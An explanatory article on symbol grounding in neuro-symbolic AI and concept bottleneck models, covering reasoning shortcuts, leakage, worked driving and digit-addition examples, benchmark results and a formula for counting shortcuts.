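# Can people trust the named symbols behind an AI decision?

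## What can a person inspect in a decision made from named symbols?

Some AI systems reach a decision in two steps. First, a neural network turns an input such as a photograph into values for a short list of named symbols, such as "red light" or "pedestrian". Then a second part uses explicit rules or a simple formula to get a decision from those values. The design appeals to researchers working on driving, medical diagnosis and other tasks where mistakes can cause serious harm, because people can write safety requirements into the rules and see afterwards which symbols led to a decision. An ordinary neural network is much harder to inspect because the numbers between its input and output have no names.

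Reading the symbols only helps if they stand for what their names suggest. The symbol "red light" is a number that the network computes, and training, not a programmer, determines which image features raise it. The link between a symbol and what it stands for in the input is its *grounding*. The network that computes the symbols is the *concept extractor*, and the part that derives the decision from them is the *inference layer*. Papers often call the symbols "learned concepts" and the decision the "label". The *true concept* is the property of the scene itself, such as whether a pedestrian is there, regardless of what the system computes.

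### One decision, step by step

*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues, 2026), an introduction to the field, uses a simplified driving task. Given a picture from a car's camera at a junction, the system has to decide whether the car stops or goes. The rule is that the car stops if and only if a red light or a pedestrian is present.

Suppose the concept extractor gives "red light" a probability of 0.9 and "pedestrian" a probability of 0.2. Two yes-or-no symbols allow four scenes. If the system treats the symbols as independent, it calculates the probability of each scene by multiplying the probabilities of the two symbols' values in that scene.

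| Red light | Pedestrian | Probability | Decision under the rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| yes | yes | 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 | stop |
| yes | no | 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 | stop |
| no | yes | 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 | stop |
| no | no | 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 | go |

The first three rows add up to 0.92, the probability of "stop", so the car stops. A quicker way to get this number is to subtract from 1 the probability of the only scene in which the car may go: 1 − 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.92.

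Designers choose whether to assume independence. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (Marra, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) lists the idea that such systems need this assumption as one of the field's misconceptions. The choice matters little for this picture, because even without the assumption the two probabilities put the answer between 0.9 (if pedestrians appear only where there is also a red light) and 1 (if the two overlap as little as the numbers allow).

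The same procedure works for more symbols and longer rules. It lists every combination of symbol values, keeps those for which the rules yield the decision, and adds up their probabilities. Each added yes-or-no symbol doubles the list, so 20 symbols give more than a million combinations. DeepProbLog, a programming language that joins neural networks to probabilistic logic, avoids the full list in many cases by compiling the rules into a more compact form before it computes the probability.

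A person can also change a symbol's value and have the system compute the decision again, which researchers call an *intervention*. Setting "pedestrian" to 0 lowers the probability of stopping only slightly, from 0.92 to 0.9. Setting "red light" to 0 and leaving "pedestrian" unchanged lowers it to 0.2, and the car goes. So this decision depended almost entirely on the symbol "red light", and anyone who has the two numbers and the rule can check that.

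### Where the symbols come from

A *neuro-symbolic predictor* joins a concept extractor to an inference layer that applies rules given in advance. Developers usually train it on images labeled only with the right decision, not with the lights and people they contain. Marconato and colleagues note that labels for these contents, called *concept annotations*, are expensive to collect.

The extractor still learns something about the symbols from training on decisions. If the recorded decision for the junction picture is "stop", training adjusts the network to move 0.92 closer to 1, which a higher value for either symbol would do. If the recorded decision is "go", both values have to fall. The network therefore learns that at least one symbol should be active in "stop" images and neither in "go" images. It can't learn more than this about "red light" because the training data have no separate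 entry for it.

In a *concept bottleneck model*, the symbols usually come from annotations. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues named the design in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), though they trace the idea to 2009 work on faces and animals. One of their systems graded arthritis from knee x-rays by first predicting 10 symbols that radiologists had assessed, including bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. Another sorted photographs into 200 bird species by first predicting 112 attributes, such as wing color and beak shape.

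The inference layer of a concept bottleneck model usually learns how to get from symbols to decisions, rather than using rules people wrote. It is typically simple enough to read. For the birds, Koh and colleagues used a linear layer, which multiplies each symbol's value by a weight and adds up the results. For the knees, they used a small three-layer network, which is harder to follow. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) describe the linear version as part of the standard design in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* A linear layer could learn the driving rule by giving both symbols a large positive weight and setting a threshold for stopping that either symbol can pass by itself.

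How firmly the annotations hold the symbols in place depends on the training. Koh and colleagues compared three procedures:

- *Independent* training teaches the extractor to reproduce the annotations, and separately teaches the inference layer to get from the annotations to the decision.
- *Sequential* training starts with the extractor and then teaches the inference layer on the extractor's own output, errors included.
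- *Joint* training teaches both at once, with a number λ that sets how much accuracy on the annotations counts relative to accuracy on the decisions.

As λ approaches 0, joint training becomes more like training an ordinary network. The annotations have less and less influence on what the symbols respond to, even though the symbols keep their names. So a person can't tell from the label "concept bottleneck model" how much human annotation shaped a symbol's meaning.

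### Four ways of building in the rules

Marconato and colleagues describe four main types of neuro-symbolic predictor, which differ in how they connect the rules to the network.

- Probabilistic logic adds up the probabilities of all symbol combinations that yield a decision, as in the table above.
- A penalty for breaking rules, known as the semantic loss, trains a network that outputs both symbols and decision, and the penalty grows as the network puts more probability on combinations that contradict the rules.
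- Fuzzy logic treats the symbols' values as degrees of truth between 0 and 1 and replaces "and", "or" and "not" with arithmetic.
- Abduction works backwards from the recorded decision to the closest symbol values that would produce it under the rules, and then trains the extractor on those values as if a person had supplied them.

When the extractor is completely certain of every symbol, fully trained systems of all four types give the same decision as ordinary logic. When the extractor is uncertain, the systems can differ. Fuzzy logic may treat two equivalent rules differently. With a common choice of arithmetic, "a or b" becomes a + b − ab, which again gives 0.92 for the junction picture. But "red light or red light" then gives 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.81 = 0.99, although it is logically equivalent to "red light", which has a value of 0.9.

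Unlike the other methods, the penalty method uses its rules only to train the network, which then makes decisions without them. A person can read "red light: 0.9" from the network, apply the rule and arrive at "stop". That derivation is plausible, but the system did not carry it out. Marra and colleagues see an advantage in systems that keep using their rules after training, because people can then inspect the reasoning while the system is in use.

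### What the reading shows and what it assumes

If the rules did produce the decision about the junction picture, a person can establish that "red light" entered the rule at 0.9 and "pedestrian" at 0.2, that "stop" followed with probability 0.92, and that it would not have followed without "red light". These findings are as certain as checked arithmetic. Marra and colleagues call such explanations faithful to the symbolic computation, but add that they do not explain how the network arrived at its symbols.

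Most people who read "stop, because of a red light" will take it as a statement about the road, and that takes a further step. Marconato and colleagues describe a system that confuses pedestrians with red lights. A pedestrian appears, the system correctly stops, and its explanation cites a red light that is not there. As a record of the computation the explanation is accurate. It misinforms the reader about the scene all the same, and the correct decision gives no reason to suspect it. (If a mix-up of this kind leaves every training decision correct, researchers call it a *reasoning shortcut*.)

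Interventions have the same limit. When a radiologist switches off "bone spur" and the arthritis grade drops, the radiologist learns only how the system uses that symbol. Koh and colleagues stress that they study changes to values inside the model, and that a symbol can be useful even if what it names has no causal role in the world. They give the example of swelling, which might accompany arthritis closely enough to predict it without causing it.

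Formal proof also can't show that a symbol means what its name suggests. An engineer can prove that the car stops whenever the symbol "pedestrian" equals 1. The proof takes one line because the rule contains exactly that condition, and it holds whether pedestrians, mailboxes or shadows make the symbol equal 1. A guarantee that the car stops for people also requires the symbol to respond to people. Marra and colleagues therefore consider a guarantee useful only if the symbols mean the same thing in the network as in the human specification. Otherwise, a system may provably satisfy its specification and still not do what its users wanted.

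Even when the symbols are sound, a person can inspect only so much in practice. Marra and colleagues consider these systems interpretable by design only while the reasoning stays reasonably small. Bogani and colleagues kept each concept bottleneck model in their experiment to six symbols to limit the mental load on the people using it. A person could in principle inspect all 112 attributes of the bird classifier, but few people would do so for every photograph.

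### Two requirements for trusting a name

The symbol "red light" means red light only if it is active when a red light is present and at no other time. This must also be true for unfamiliar inputs, such as pictures taken in snow or in a country that mounts its traffic lights differently. Annotated images allow a partial test. Koh and colleagues compared their symbols with the annotations on images held out of training and found an average error of about 3 percent for the bird attributes. They take low error as a sign that interventions will be meaningful, but caution that a model that has learned the wrong cue can still have low error if the test images are skewed. For example, if every test picture with a red light also shows a line of braking cars, a symbol that tracks brake lights will score well.

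The symbol must also pass no other information to the decision. Symbol values are often fractions, which can carry more information than a yes or a no. For example, a network might output 0.90 for a red light on a dry road and 0.97 for a red light on a wet one. A person would correctly read either number as "red light", but a learned inference layer can use the difference to base part of the decision on the state of the road, for which the system has no symbol. Researchers call this extra information *leakage*. The bottleneck forces everything the decision takes from the image to go through the symbols' values, but it does not prevent leakage because it does not limit what those values contain.

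A symbol can meet either requirement and fail the other. The wet-road symbol is right about red lights in every picture but also carries extra information. A symbol named "red light" that is on for pedestrians and off for everything else carries only one fact, but that fact doesn't match its name. A good score on annotated images therefore helps test the first requirement but doesn't show whether the symbol meets the second.

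### Two older warnings about names

In 1976, the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained about suggestive names, which he called "wishful mnemonics", in *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, a mocking paper about bad habits in AI research. In an online summary of the same title, Ireson-Paine explains them as names for what the programmer would like the program to do, as opposed to what it does. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, quotes the central passage, in which McDermott argues that a researcher who calls a program's main loop "UNDERSTAND" is "(until proven innocent) merely begging the question" and may mislead many people, especially the researcher. McDermott advised calling the loop "G0034" instead and seeing whether anyone could still be convinced that it implements some part of understanding.

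The same advice applies to the car. If we rename the two symbols G0034 and G0035, the rule becomes "stop if and only if G0034 or G0035". With values of 0.9 and 0.2, the probability of stopping is still 0.92, and every intervention gives the same result as before, because the names play no part in the computation. To find out which symbol should be called "red light", a person would have to compare the values with the pictures, and a ready-made name makes it easy to forget that nobody has done so. The problem is, if anything, worse than it was in 1976, because McDermott's researcher could read the code of the loop called "UNDERSTAND", whereas the code behind "red light" is a trained network, which is harder to read.

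In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, the psychologist Stevan Harnad (1990) asks where a symbol's meaning could come from. He describes a symbol system as a set of tokens that explicit rules combine based only on their shapes. People can interpret the tokens, but the interpretation is "parasitic on the meanings in our heads". Harnad compares this to learning Chinese as a first language from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary, where every entry leads to more entries and never to a thing in the world.

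The remedy that Harnad sketched resembles the two-step design. Detectors, with neural networks as a natural candidate, would learn to pick out categories such as "horse" from sensory input, and the names of those categories would be the basic symbols. A neuro-symbolic predictor's symbols are also connected to the world, because they respond to what the camera records. But in Harnad's scheme, a detector learns to tell horses from everything else before the category is named. In a predictor trained on decisions alone, the name is there from the start and the training examples are about stopping and going, so the symbol named "red light" may respond to something else in the picture. Harnad thought that people who expected to connect a finished symbolic module to sensors radically underestimated how hard it is to pick out the things that symbols refer to.

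### Why the names look safe

People who write logic programs by hand have good reason to trust the names in them, because the same person picks the symbols, names them, and decides where to use each one. If the program contains the fact that picture 7 shows a red light, someone either entered that fact deliberately or wrote the code that added it. A wrong fact is then an ordinary mistake that the author can find and correct.

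Marconato and colleagues expect researchers and users to carry this habit over to neuro-symbolic predictors and assume that names and meanings match by construction. Their example is the addition of two digits. A programmer would define ten symbols for the possible values of the left digit, ten for the right, and a rule for the sum. In a logic program, the first ten symbols refer to the left digit because the programmer uses them that way. In a neuro-symbolic predictor, the programmer still writes the rule, but training determines when each symbol is active. A network trained only on sums may use the first ten symbols for the right digit and the other ten for the left. Given a 3 and a 5, it would then output a 5 and a 3, and the rule would still return 8.

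## How can a decision be right when its symbols are wrong?

Swapping two digits does not change their sum, and many other rules can also give the right result from wrong symbols. A symbol is *misassigned* if it stands for something other than what its name suggests. Badly trained systems often have misassigned symbols, but their decisions are usually poor as well. A system with a reasoning shortcut has misassigned symbols but still follows its rules and makes correct decisions on its training data, so those decisions do not reveal the problem.

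### Two symbols that can change places

In the driving example, either symbol is enough to stop the car. Suppose the concept extractor has learned the two symbols in reverse, so that "red light" responds to pedestrians and "pedestrian" responds to red lights.

| In the scene | Right decision | Active symbols after the swap | Decision after the swap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| neither | go | none | go |
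| a pedestrian | stop | "red light" | stop |
| a red light | stop | "pedestrian" | stop |
| both | stop | both | stop |

Every decision is correct, and the four rows cover every scene that the rule can distinguish, so adding more pictures to the training set would not expose the swap.

The swap doesn't change the training score either. If the values 0.9 and 0.2 change places, the probability of stopping is still 0.92, so training on decisions doesn't favor the version whose names are correct.

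Other misassignments can also produce correct decisions. In one example from Marconato and colleagues, "red light" is active for both pedestrians and red lights. The symbol "pedestrian" could then stay off in every picture without changing a decision. This is worse than a swap, which a person could fix by exchanging the two names. When one symbol covers both pedestrians and red lights, the symbols no longer show which is present, and renaming them can't recover that information.

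The rule does exclude some errors. If an extractor failed to detect pedestrians, it would output no active symbols in the second row of the table, the car would go, and training would correct the mistake.

### Different digits with the same sums

Marconato and colleagues give a second example, in which a system learns to add handwritten digits from only two training examples. One shows a 4 and a 5 with the sum 9, and the other shows a 2 and a 3 with the sum 5. The network reads each digit separately, and nobody tells it which digit is which. It could learn the following readings:

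| Digit in the picture | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Digit the system reads | 4 | 1 | 3 | 6 |

The system then computes 3 + 6 = 9 for the first example and 4 + 1 = 5 for the second. Both sums are right, although it has misread all four digits.

More data would help here, unlike in the driving example. Given a 2 and a 4, the system would compute 4 + 3 = 7 instead of 6, so training on that pair would rule out these readings. The problem arises because the rule allows many pairs of digits for each sum and the training set is too small to settle which pair is meant. In the driving example, the rule alone is enough to cause the problem. Both cases also require a network flexible enough to learn the wrong readings, as most modern networks are.

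### The definition in symbols

Let g be the true concepts of an input and α(g) the symbols that the system reports for it. The function α is called the *remapping*. Let β be the function that applies the rules, so that β(g) is the right decision. A perfectly grounded system has α(g) = g for every g. A reasoning shortcut is a remapping that meets two conditions:

- α(g) ≠ g for at least one possible combination of true concepts;
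- β(α(g)) = β(g) for every combination that occurs in the training data.

In the driving example, if g is "pedestrian only", then α(g) is "red light only", and β returns "stop" for both. A real extractor outputs probabilities, so the full definition also lets α return a mixture of combinations.

Under an earlier definition, from *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023), a system has a reasoning shortcut if it reaches the best possible score on the training set with symbols that do not match the true concepts. This excludes systems that further ordinary training would improve. The standard is strict because systems that work on real photographs rarely reach that score. In practice, researchers also use the term for systems that merely decide well with poor symbols.

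Whether a task allows shortcuts depends on its rules and data, and researchers can sometimes count the possible remappings before any training. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to symmetries in the rules, such as the fact that "A or B" means the same as "B or A".

### How this differs from a spurious correlation

"Shortcut" has an older meaning in machine learning, where it refers to relying on a *spurious correlation*, a feature that accompanies the right answer in the training data but has no reliable connection to it. An image classifier may learn to recognize a watermark or background that appears with one class of pictures, and medical classifiers have used text printed on x-ray images. Testing a classifier on pictures without the watermark reveals the problem, because its decisions get worse.

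A reasoning shortcut can arise from ambiguity in the rule, even when the pictures contain no misleading feature. The swapped driving system responds to real pedestrians and real red lights, and its decisions stay correct even if every combination of the two is equally common.

Reasoning shortcuts and spurious correlations can overlap. Marconato and colleagues noted in 2023 that selective sampling can cause either one. In the two-example addition task, a gap in the data allows a reasoning shortcut. A symbol can also pick up a spurious correlation, as when "red light" responds to the brake lights of waiting cars. A developer would address the two problems differently. More varied pictures are a natural remedy for reliance on a watermark, but they don't help separate two symbols that the rule treats as interchangeable.

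### What goes wrong when people rely on the symbols

The swapped system reports a red light when it stops for a pedestrian, so a passenger who sees no red light might reasonably conclude that the car has stopped for nothing. If the passenger then corrects "red light" to 0, both symbols are off and the rule returns "go" with the pedestrian still in front of the car. The correction is safe only if the passenger also notices that "pedestrian" is off and switches it on.

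Symbols also carry their faults into new tasks. Developers like the two-step design partly because they can keep a trained extractor and give it new rules. The standard example of how this fails is an autonomous ambulance, which Marconato and colleagues introduced in 2023. In an emergency the ambulance may cross a red light, provided that no pedestrian is on the road. Suppose its engineers take the extractor from the ordinary car, with the two symbols swapped:

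1. A pedestrian is on the road, and there is no red light.
2. The extractor reports "red light" as active and "pedestrian" as inactive.
3. The emergency rule allows the vehicle to pass a red light if "pedestrian" is inactive.
4. The ambulance drives towards the pedestrian.

At a real red light on an empty road, the same ambulance would wait, because its extractor would output "pedestrian". The new rule is correct, and the extractor caused no wrong decisions in its old task. The failure appears only when a rule treats pedestrians and red lights differently.

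Further training may spread the fault. In their 2026 introduction, Marconato and colleagues imagine developers who add a symbol for stop signs and a rule that the car must stop at them. The extractor may learn to apply the red-light symbol, whose meaning is already corrupted, to stop signs too.

Formal verification has a similar weakness, because a proof about the symbol "pedestrian" covers whatever activates that symbol. In one form of verification, engineers check a driving network against a requirement such as "the car always stops for pedestrians", and a separate trained extractor, supplied by a third party, defines what counts as a pedestrian. If that extractor responds to red lights, the proof shows that the car stops at red lights.

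### Uses for which the fault does not matter

A reasoning shortcut does no harm to someone who needs only correct decisions, as long as the inputs stay familiar and the rules stay the same. By definition, a system with a reasoning shortcut makes the right decision for every combination of true concepts in its training data, so it can be just as accurate as a well-grounded system. If an office needs only the total of two handwritten digits, it doesn't matter whether the system has read them in the right order.

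A system that applies its rules while in use also never returns a decision that contradicts them, given the symbols it has reported. For Marconato and colleagues, this is one reason why shortcuts do not make neuro-symbolic predictors unusable. But the guarantee covers only the reported symbols. The ambulance in the example follows its emergency rule because the rule mentions only the symbol "pedestrian", and that symbol is off. On familiar data with the original rules, a decision that follows the rules for the reported symbols also follows them for the real scene. On unfamiliar data or with different rules, such a decision can break the rules for the real scene.

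Some confusions are harmless in many new tasks too. A car that has to stop for any obstacle can mix up types of obstacle without much risk, but it needs to tell pedestrians from red lights. Marconato and colleagues also describe an agent that must collect a pickaxe and a gem, in either order, before it goes to a door. Swapping the symbols for the two objects does not hurt the agent's performance on this task, but it can on a later task that needs only the gem.

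### Tests with every combination in the data

These examples show that shortcuts are possible, but not that training produces them. In 2023, Marconato and colleagues ran experiments to find out how often it does, using three types of system: DeepProbLog, the semantic loss, and Logic Tensor Networks, which use fuzzy logic.

The researchers gave the systems two small tasks with *exhaustive* data, meaning the training set contained every possible combination of true concepts. One task was to add two handwritten digits, and the other was to say whether the number of 1s among three bits is odd. For each type of system and each task, they trained models from different random starting points until 30 had almost perfect scores. They then checked how many of those 30 had a reasoning shortcut.

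| Task | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Odd or even number of 1s | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Sum of two digits | 96.7% | 82.9% | 100% |
| Either task, each object processed separately | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The three-bit result is especially surprising because the network had no pictures to interpret. It received the true bits as input and could have passed them on unchanged. But each of the two answers fits four of the eight combinations of bits, and every near-perfect model learned a different assignment from the intended one.

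The last row shows how much the design of the extractor matters. A network that takes both digits as input together can output any pair with the right sum, such as 0 and 8 for a 3 and a 5. If one network reads each digit separately, it has to read a 3 the same way wherever it appears. The example with two 3s and the sum 6 then means that it must read a 3 as 3, and the other examples with two identical digits determine the remaining readings in the same way.

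Both tasks are tiny and their objects are easy to separate, so the percentages are weak evidence of how common shortcuts are in deployed systems. But they do show that plenty of clean data and a correct rule are not enough to prevent shortcuts, since these systems had all the possible data.

### Measuring decisions and symbols separately

On harder tasks few models are near-perfect, so researchers usually compare a score for the decisions with a score for the symbols. Most of them use *F1*, which combines two proportions. For the symbol "pedestrian", *precision* is the share of pictures with the symbol active that really contain a pedestrian. *Recall* is the share of pictures with a pedestrian in which the symbol is active. F1 is their harmonic mean:

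F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose 100 pictures contain a pedestrian and the symbol is active in 80 pictures, 60 of which contain a pedestrian. Precision is then 0.75, recall is 0.6, and F1 is about 0.67, or 67 on a scale from 0 to 100. Accuracy can be misleadingly high for a symbol that names something rare. If 100 out of 1,000 pictures contain a pedestrian, a symbol that is never active is right 90 percent of the time, but its F1 is 0. For a whole system, researchers average the F1 scores of its symbols and, separately, those of its decisions.

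Marconato and colleagues used F1 to score systems on digit addition after training them on only 16 of the 100 possible pairs, 8 made of even digits and 8 made of odd ones. All the systems processed each digit separately, which had eliminated shortcuts when the data were complete but did not help here. The system trained with the semantic loss got almost every sum right while misidentifying almost every digit, with a decision F1 of 99.3 and a symbol F1 of 0.2. Logic Tensor Networks had similar results, scoring 98.1 and 0.3.

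### Real driving scenes

The same researchers then used BDD-OIA, a collection of real dashcam images. A system must decide which actions are possible: moving forward, stopping, turning left and turning right. It uses 21 yes-or-no symbols for things such as traffic lights, pedestrians and other obstacles. The images come with labels for these symbols, so the researchers could score the symbols even when they had not trained the system on those labels. They tested DeepProbLog, the only one of their three systems that guarantees compliance with the safety rules.

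| Training | Decision F1 | Symbol F1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Decisions only | 71.4 | 39.4 |
| Decisions and concept annotations | 68.2 | 60.5 |
| Extractor trained on annotations only | 64.8 | 60.3 |

The system with the best decisions had by far the worst symbols. A developer who compared the three systems by decision F1 alone would choose it. For some actions, it reported the same combination of symbols regardless of which relevant objects were in the scene.

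The researchers repeated each experiment ten times. With training on decisions only, the standard deviation across runs was 0.1 for decision F1 and 6.2 for symbol F1. The runs reached nearly identical decision scores with symbols of quite different quality, as one would expect if the decisions do not determine the symbols.

Shortcuts cause only part of the symbol error. Even an extractor trained directly on the annotations reached only about 60, so the symbols are hard to learn from these pictures. Some annotations are also poor, and in many images that allow a left turn, they mark the relevant concepts as absent. The gap of about 21 points between training with and without annotations better indicates what the model fails to learn from decisions alone. The strict definition of a reasoning shortcut also does not quite apply, because a decision F1 of 71.4 is far from perfect.

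### Later tests, and the ambulance put to the test

In *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024), Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues collected tasks of this kind in rsbench, a public test suite. They also added SDD-OIA, a simulated version of the driving task that lets researchers control what each scene contains. This allowed them to try the ambulance example by keeping the symbols, changing the rules so that the vehicle may cross red lights in an emergency, and measuring the decisions again.

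The table gives decision F1 and then symbol F1, both from 0 to 100. In the colored-shapes task, the system decides whether several images follow the same pattern. The last column gives decision F1 under the ambulance rules.

| System | Digit sums with gaps | Colored shapes | Simulated driving | Ambulance rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepProbLog | 94 / 6 | 87 / 25 | 80 / 49 | 62 |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 66 / 5 | 77 / 35 | 82 / 46 | 72 |
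| Concept bottleneck model | 89 / 44 | 36 / 59 | 60 / 61 | 45 |

The two systems with given rules again made fair to good decisions with poor symbols. In the digit task, DeepProbLog used only about half of the available digits, so it had merged some digits, not just swapped them. The concept bottleneck model had the best symbols in all three tasks because Bortolotti and colleagues gave it annotations for a small number of examples, about 700 in the driving task. Its decisions were weak in two of the tasks, which they attribute to a linear inference layer too simple for the rules.

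All three systems got worse under the ambulance rules, and DeepProbLog fell by 18 points. Misassigned symbols may not explain the whole drop, because the change of task was itself hard. An ordinary neural network without named symbols fell much further, from 93 to 47. Symbol F1 also did not predict which system would drop most. Logic Tensor Networks scored slightly lower on it than DeepProbLog but lost only 10 points. An average over all symbols can hide whether a system confuses the ones it must tell apart under the new rules.

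*Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (September 2026) still lists reasoning shortcuts as a risk for systems that learn their symbols without annotations.

### Misplaced ladders in a video game

An agent that learns from rewards can develop similar faults. *GRAIL* (Shindo, Rößler and colleagues, 2026) trained agents to play the Atari games Kangaroo, Seaquest and Skiing with readable rules, such as "go right if the player is left of a ladder". For each spatial symbol, a small network takes the position of one object relative to another and returns a value between 0 and 1. In earlier systems, experts wrote these functions by hand.

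Shindo and colleagues warn that learning from rewards does not inherently prevent the symbols "left" and "right" from swapping meanings. The ladder rule gives some protection, since a swapped symbol would send the player away from the ladder. They show subtler errors in Kangaroo, where some agents with reasonable scores had a "left of ladder" symbol that was active near a ladder on a different platform. In other agents, "on ladder" was biased towards the top platform even when it was supposed to refer to a ladder further down. The researchers suspect that the large reward for reaching the top caused this.

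GRAIL has a language model write a rough definition of each symbol, and training penalizes departures from that definition to keep the symbols close to their names. The errors typically appeared when this penalty was too weak. The penalty improved scores more in some games than in others. In a simplified Kangaroo without enemies, agents scored 1,280 points on average without the penalty and up to 3,625 with it. In Seaquest the figures were 953 and 981, and agents using functions written by experts scored 983. A developer who looked only at the Seaquest scores would have had little reason to examine the symbols.

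The study presents selected examples of these errors and does not measure how common they are. Agents also improved as their symbols moved away from the language model's definitions, because "left of ladder" is useful in Kangaroo only if the player is on the same platform as the ladder. A symbol may therefore suit its task better when it differs from the everyday meaning of its name. This makes it harder to say which symbols are correct, and a person reading such a symbol would need to know its narrower meaning.

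### When a system bypasses the rules

In a case from drug discovery, the symbols were sound but the system made little use of the rules. *MARS* (DeLong, Gadiya and colleagues, 2024) describes a system, also called MARS, that predicts which biological processes a drug will set off. It uses a *knowledge graph*, a network of known facts that links 300 drugs, 9,301 proteins and 86 biological processes such as inflammation. The system learns to follow links from a drug to a process, and the path serves as the explanation. It receives a reward for reaching a correct process, and an additional reward if the path fits one of the experts' rules. In a typical rule, a drug acts on a protein, which interacts with a second protein, which takes part in the process.

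In the first experiments, most paths did not follow these rules but relied on association: if two drugs both cause one process, they probably share another. This can predict the right process, but it doesn't explain how the drug works, and it is of little use for a new drug without such data. DeLong and colleagues then shuffled the links but kept the number at each point the same. The scores hardly changed, so the predictions had depended largely on how many links each drug, protein or process had, and much less on the biology. The system had avoided the dense web of protein interactions, where it tended to have trouble finding useful paths. Thinning out that web and weighting the rules in a new way brought the paths into line with the rules.

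DeLong and colleagues also reexamined PoLo, an earlier system of the same kind. Its preferred path matched one of its rules. When they removed that rule and retrained the system, it performed just as well and still preferred the same path. The explanation therefore did not depend on the rule, even though the match had seemed to confirm that the rules were guiding the system.

DeLong and colleagues call this a reasoning shortcut, but unlike in the driving and digit examples, the fault lies in how the system gets from one name to the next. The names in the graph come from curated databases, so "inflammation" does refer to inflammation. Researchers who study question answering use the term similarly, for language models that find an answer by matching keywords and skip the intended steps. Such faults can be harder to establish than misread digits. Anyone can see that a system has read a handwritten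 2 as a 3, but DeLong and colleagues could not determine whether a path based on association is always a shortcut.

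## When do rules and examples settle what a symbol means?

A rule and a set of examples settle what the symbols mean if only one way of reading the scenes fits both. Researchers can check this before training by comparing the intended reading with every other reading the network could learn.

The remapping α turns the true concepts g of a scene into reported symbols, and β turns symbols into a decision. Any α other than the identity (α(g) = g) is a shortcut if it leaves the decision unchanged, meaning β(α(g)) = β(g), for every combination of concepts g in the training data.

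### Counting the readings that fit

In 2023, Marconato and colleagues proved a theorem that gives the number of shortcuts in a task. If A is the set of remappings that the network can learn, then

number of shortcuts = Σ (over α in A) 1[β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data] − 1.

The term 1[…] equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise, so the sum counts the remappings that always lead to the right decision. The −1 excludes the identity, which is one of them. The theorem covers only *deterministic* remappings, which turn each scene into one combination of symbols. It also assumes that each picture fully determines its true concepts, that those concepts fully determine the decision, and that the system has the right list of symbols for them.

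In the driving task, the car goes only if both symbols are off, so α must leave the empty scene unchanged. α can map each of the other three scenes (a pedestrian, a red light, or both) to any of the three combinations that mean "stop". So 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 remappings fit the rule, and 26 of them are shortcuts. One shortcut swaps the two symbols, and another maps all three scenes to "red light" alone.

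The same reasoning works for other rules. If the network can learn any remapping and the data contain every combination, each decision that fits M combinations multiplies the count by M to the power of M. The table applies this to five rules. The exclusive-or of two bits is 1 if they differ and 0 otherwise.

| Rule | Remappings that fit | Shortcuts | Shortcuts if each symbol depends only on its own true concept |
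| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stop for a red light or a pedestrian | 3³ = 27 | 26 | 0 |
| Exclusive-or of two bits | 2² × 2² = 16 | 15 | 1 |
| Odd or even number of 1s in three bits | 4⁴ × 4⁴ = 65,536 | 65,535 | 3 |
| Sum of two digits | about 5 × 10⁷⁸ | about 5 × 10⁷⁸ | 0 |
| Y = 2A + B, for two bits A and B | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Only the last rule settles what the symbols mean if the network can learn any remapping. Each of its four possible results, 0 to 3, comes from only one pair of bits, so a right answer requires the right bits. Few real tasks have this property. In the dashcam task BDD-OIA, more than 2 million combinations of the 21 symbols lead to at most 16 decisions, and adding more pictures can't change that.

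The last column shows how much the network's design can help. Suppose the "red light" symbol can respond only to red lights and the "pedestrian" symbol only to pedestrians. Both must be off in the empty scene. In a scene with only a red light, "pedestrian" stays off because it can't respond to the light, so "red light" must switch on. By the same argument, "pedestrian" must switch on in a scene with only a pedestrian.

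For the exclusive-or, one shortcut remains. A network that flips both bits turns (0, 1) into (1, 0), and the two bits still differ. With three bits, flipping any two doesn't change whether the number of 1s is odd or even. But a single network that reads all three bits has to treat them alike. If it flips one, it flips all three, which changes the answer, so this network has no shortcut. This agrees with the experiments described earlier, in which separate processing left no shortcuts when the data were complete.

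Digits are easy to process separately when each comes as its own image, but a network that takes in a whole dashcam picture can base any symbol on any part of it. Even if each symbol had to depend on a single true concept, the swap would still fit the rules and examples unless something determined which concept belongs to which symbol.

### Four things that change the count

Marconato and colleagues identify four factors in the formula, and the driving task can illustrate each of them:

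- *The rules* determine β. Replacing "stop for either" with a rule like Y = 2A + B, which has a separate decision for each scene, lowers the number of shortcuts from 26 to 0.
- *The coverage of the data* determines for which scenes the condition must hold. If no training picture shows a pedestrian and a red light together, the system may report any of the four combinations for that scene. The number of shortcuts then rises to 3 × 3 × 4 − 1 = 35.
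- *The training objective* determines what counts as a good fit. An extra penalty for reporting the same symbols for different scenes would leave only the 3! = 6 remappings that keep the three "stop" scenes apart, 5 of them shortcuts.
- *The mappings that the network can learn* make up the set A. If each symbol can depend only on its own true concept, no shortcut remains.

Coverage matters even for a network that reads each digit separately. In the two-example addition task, the training examples are 4 + 5 = 9 and 2 + 3 = 5. The first pair can be read in ten ways and the second in six, so 60 readings of these four digits fit, and 59 of them are wrong. Adding the example 5 + 5 = 10 settles the 5, and with it the 4, which leaves 6 readings. Adding 3 + 5 = 8 then settles the 3 and the 2, which removes the last shortcuts for these digits. Adding a thousand more pictures of a 4 next to a 5 instead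 would not have removed any shortcuts.

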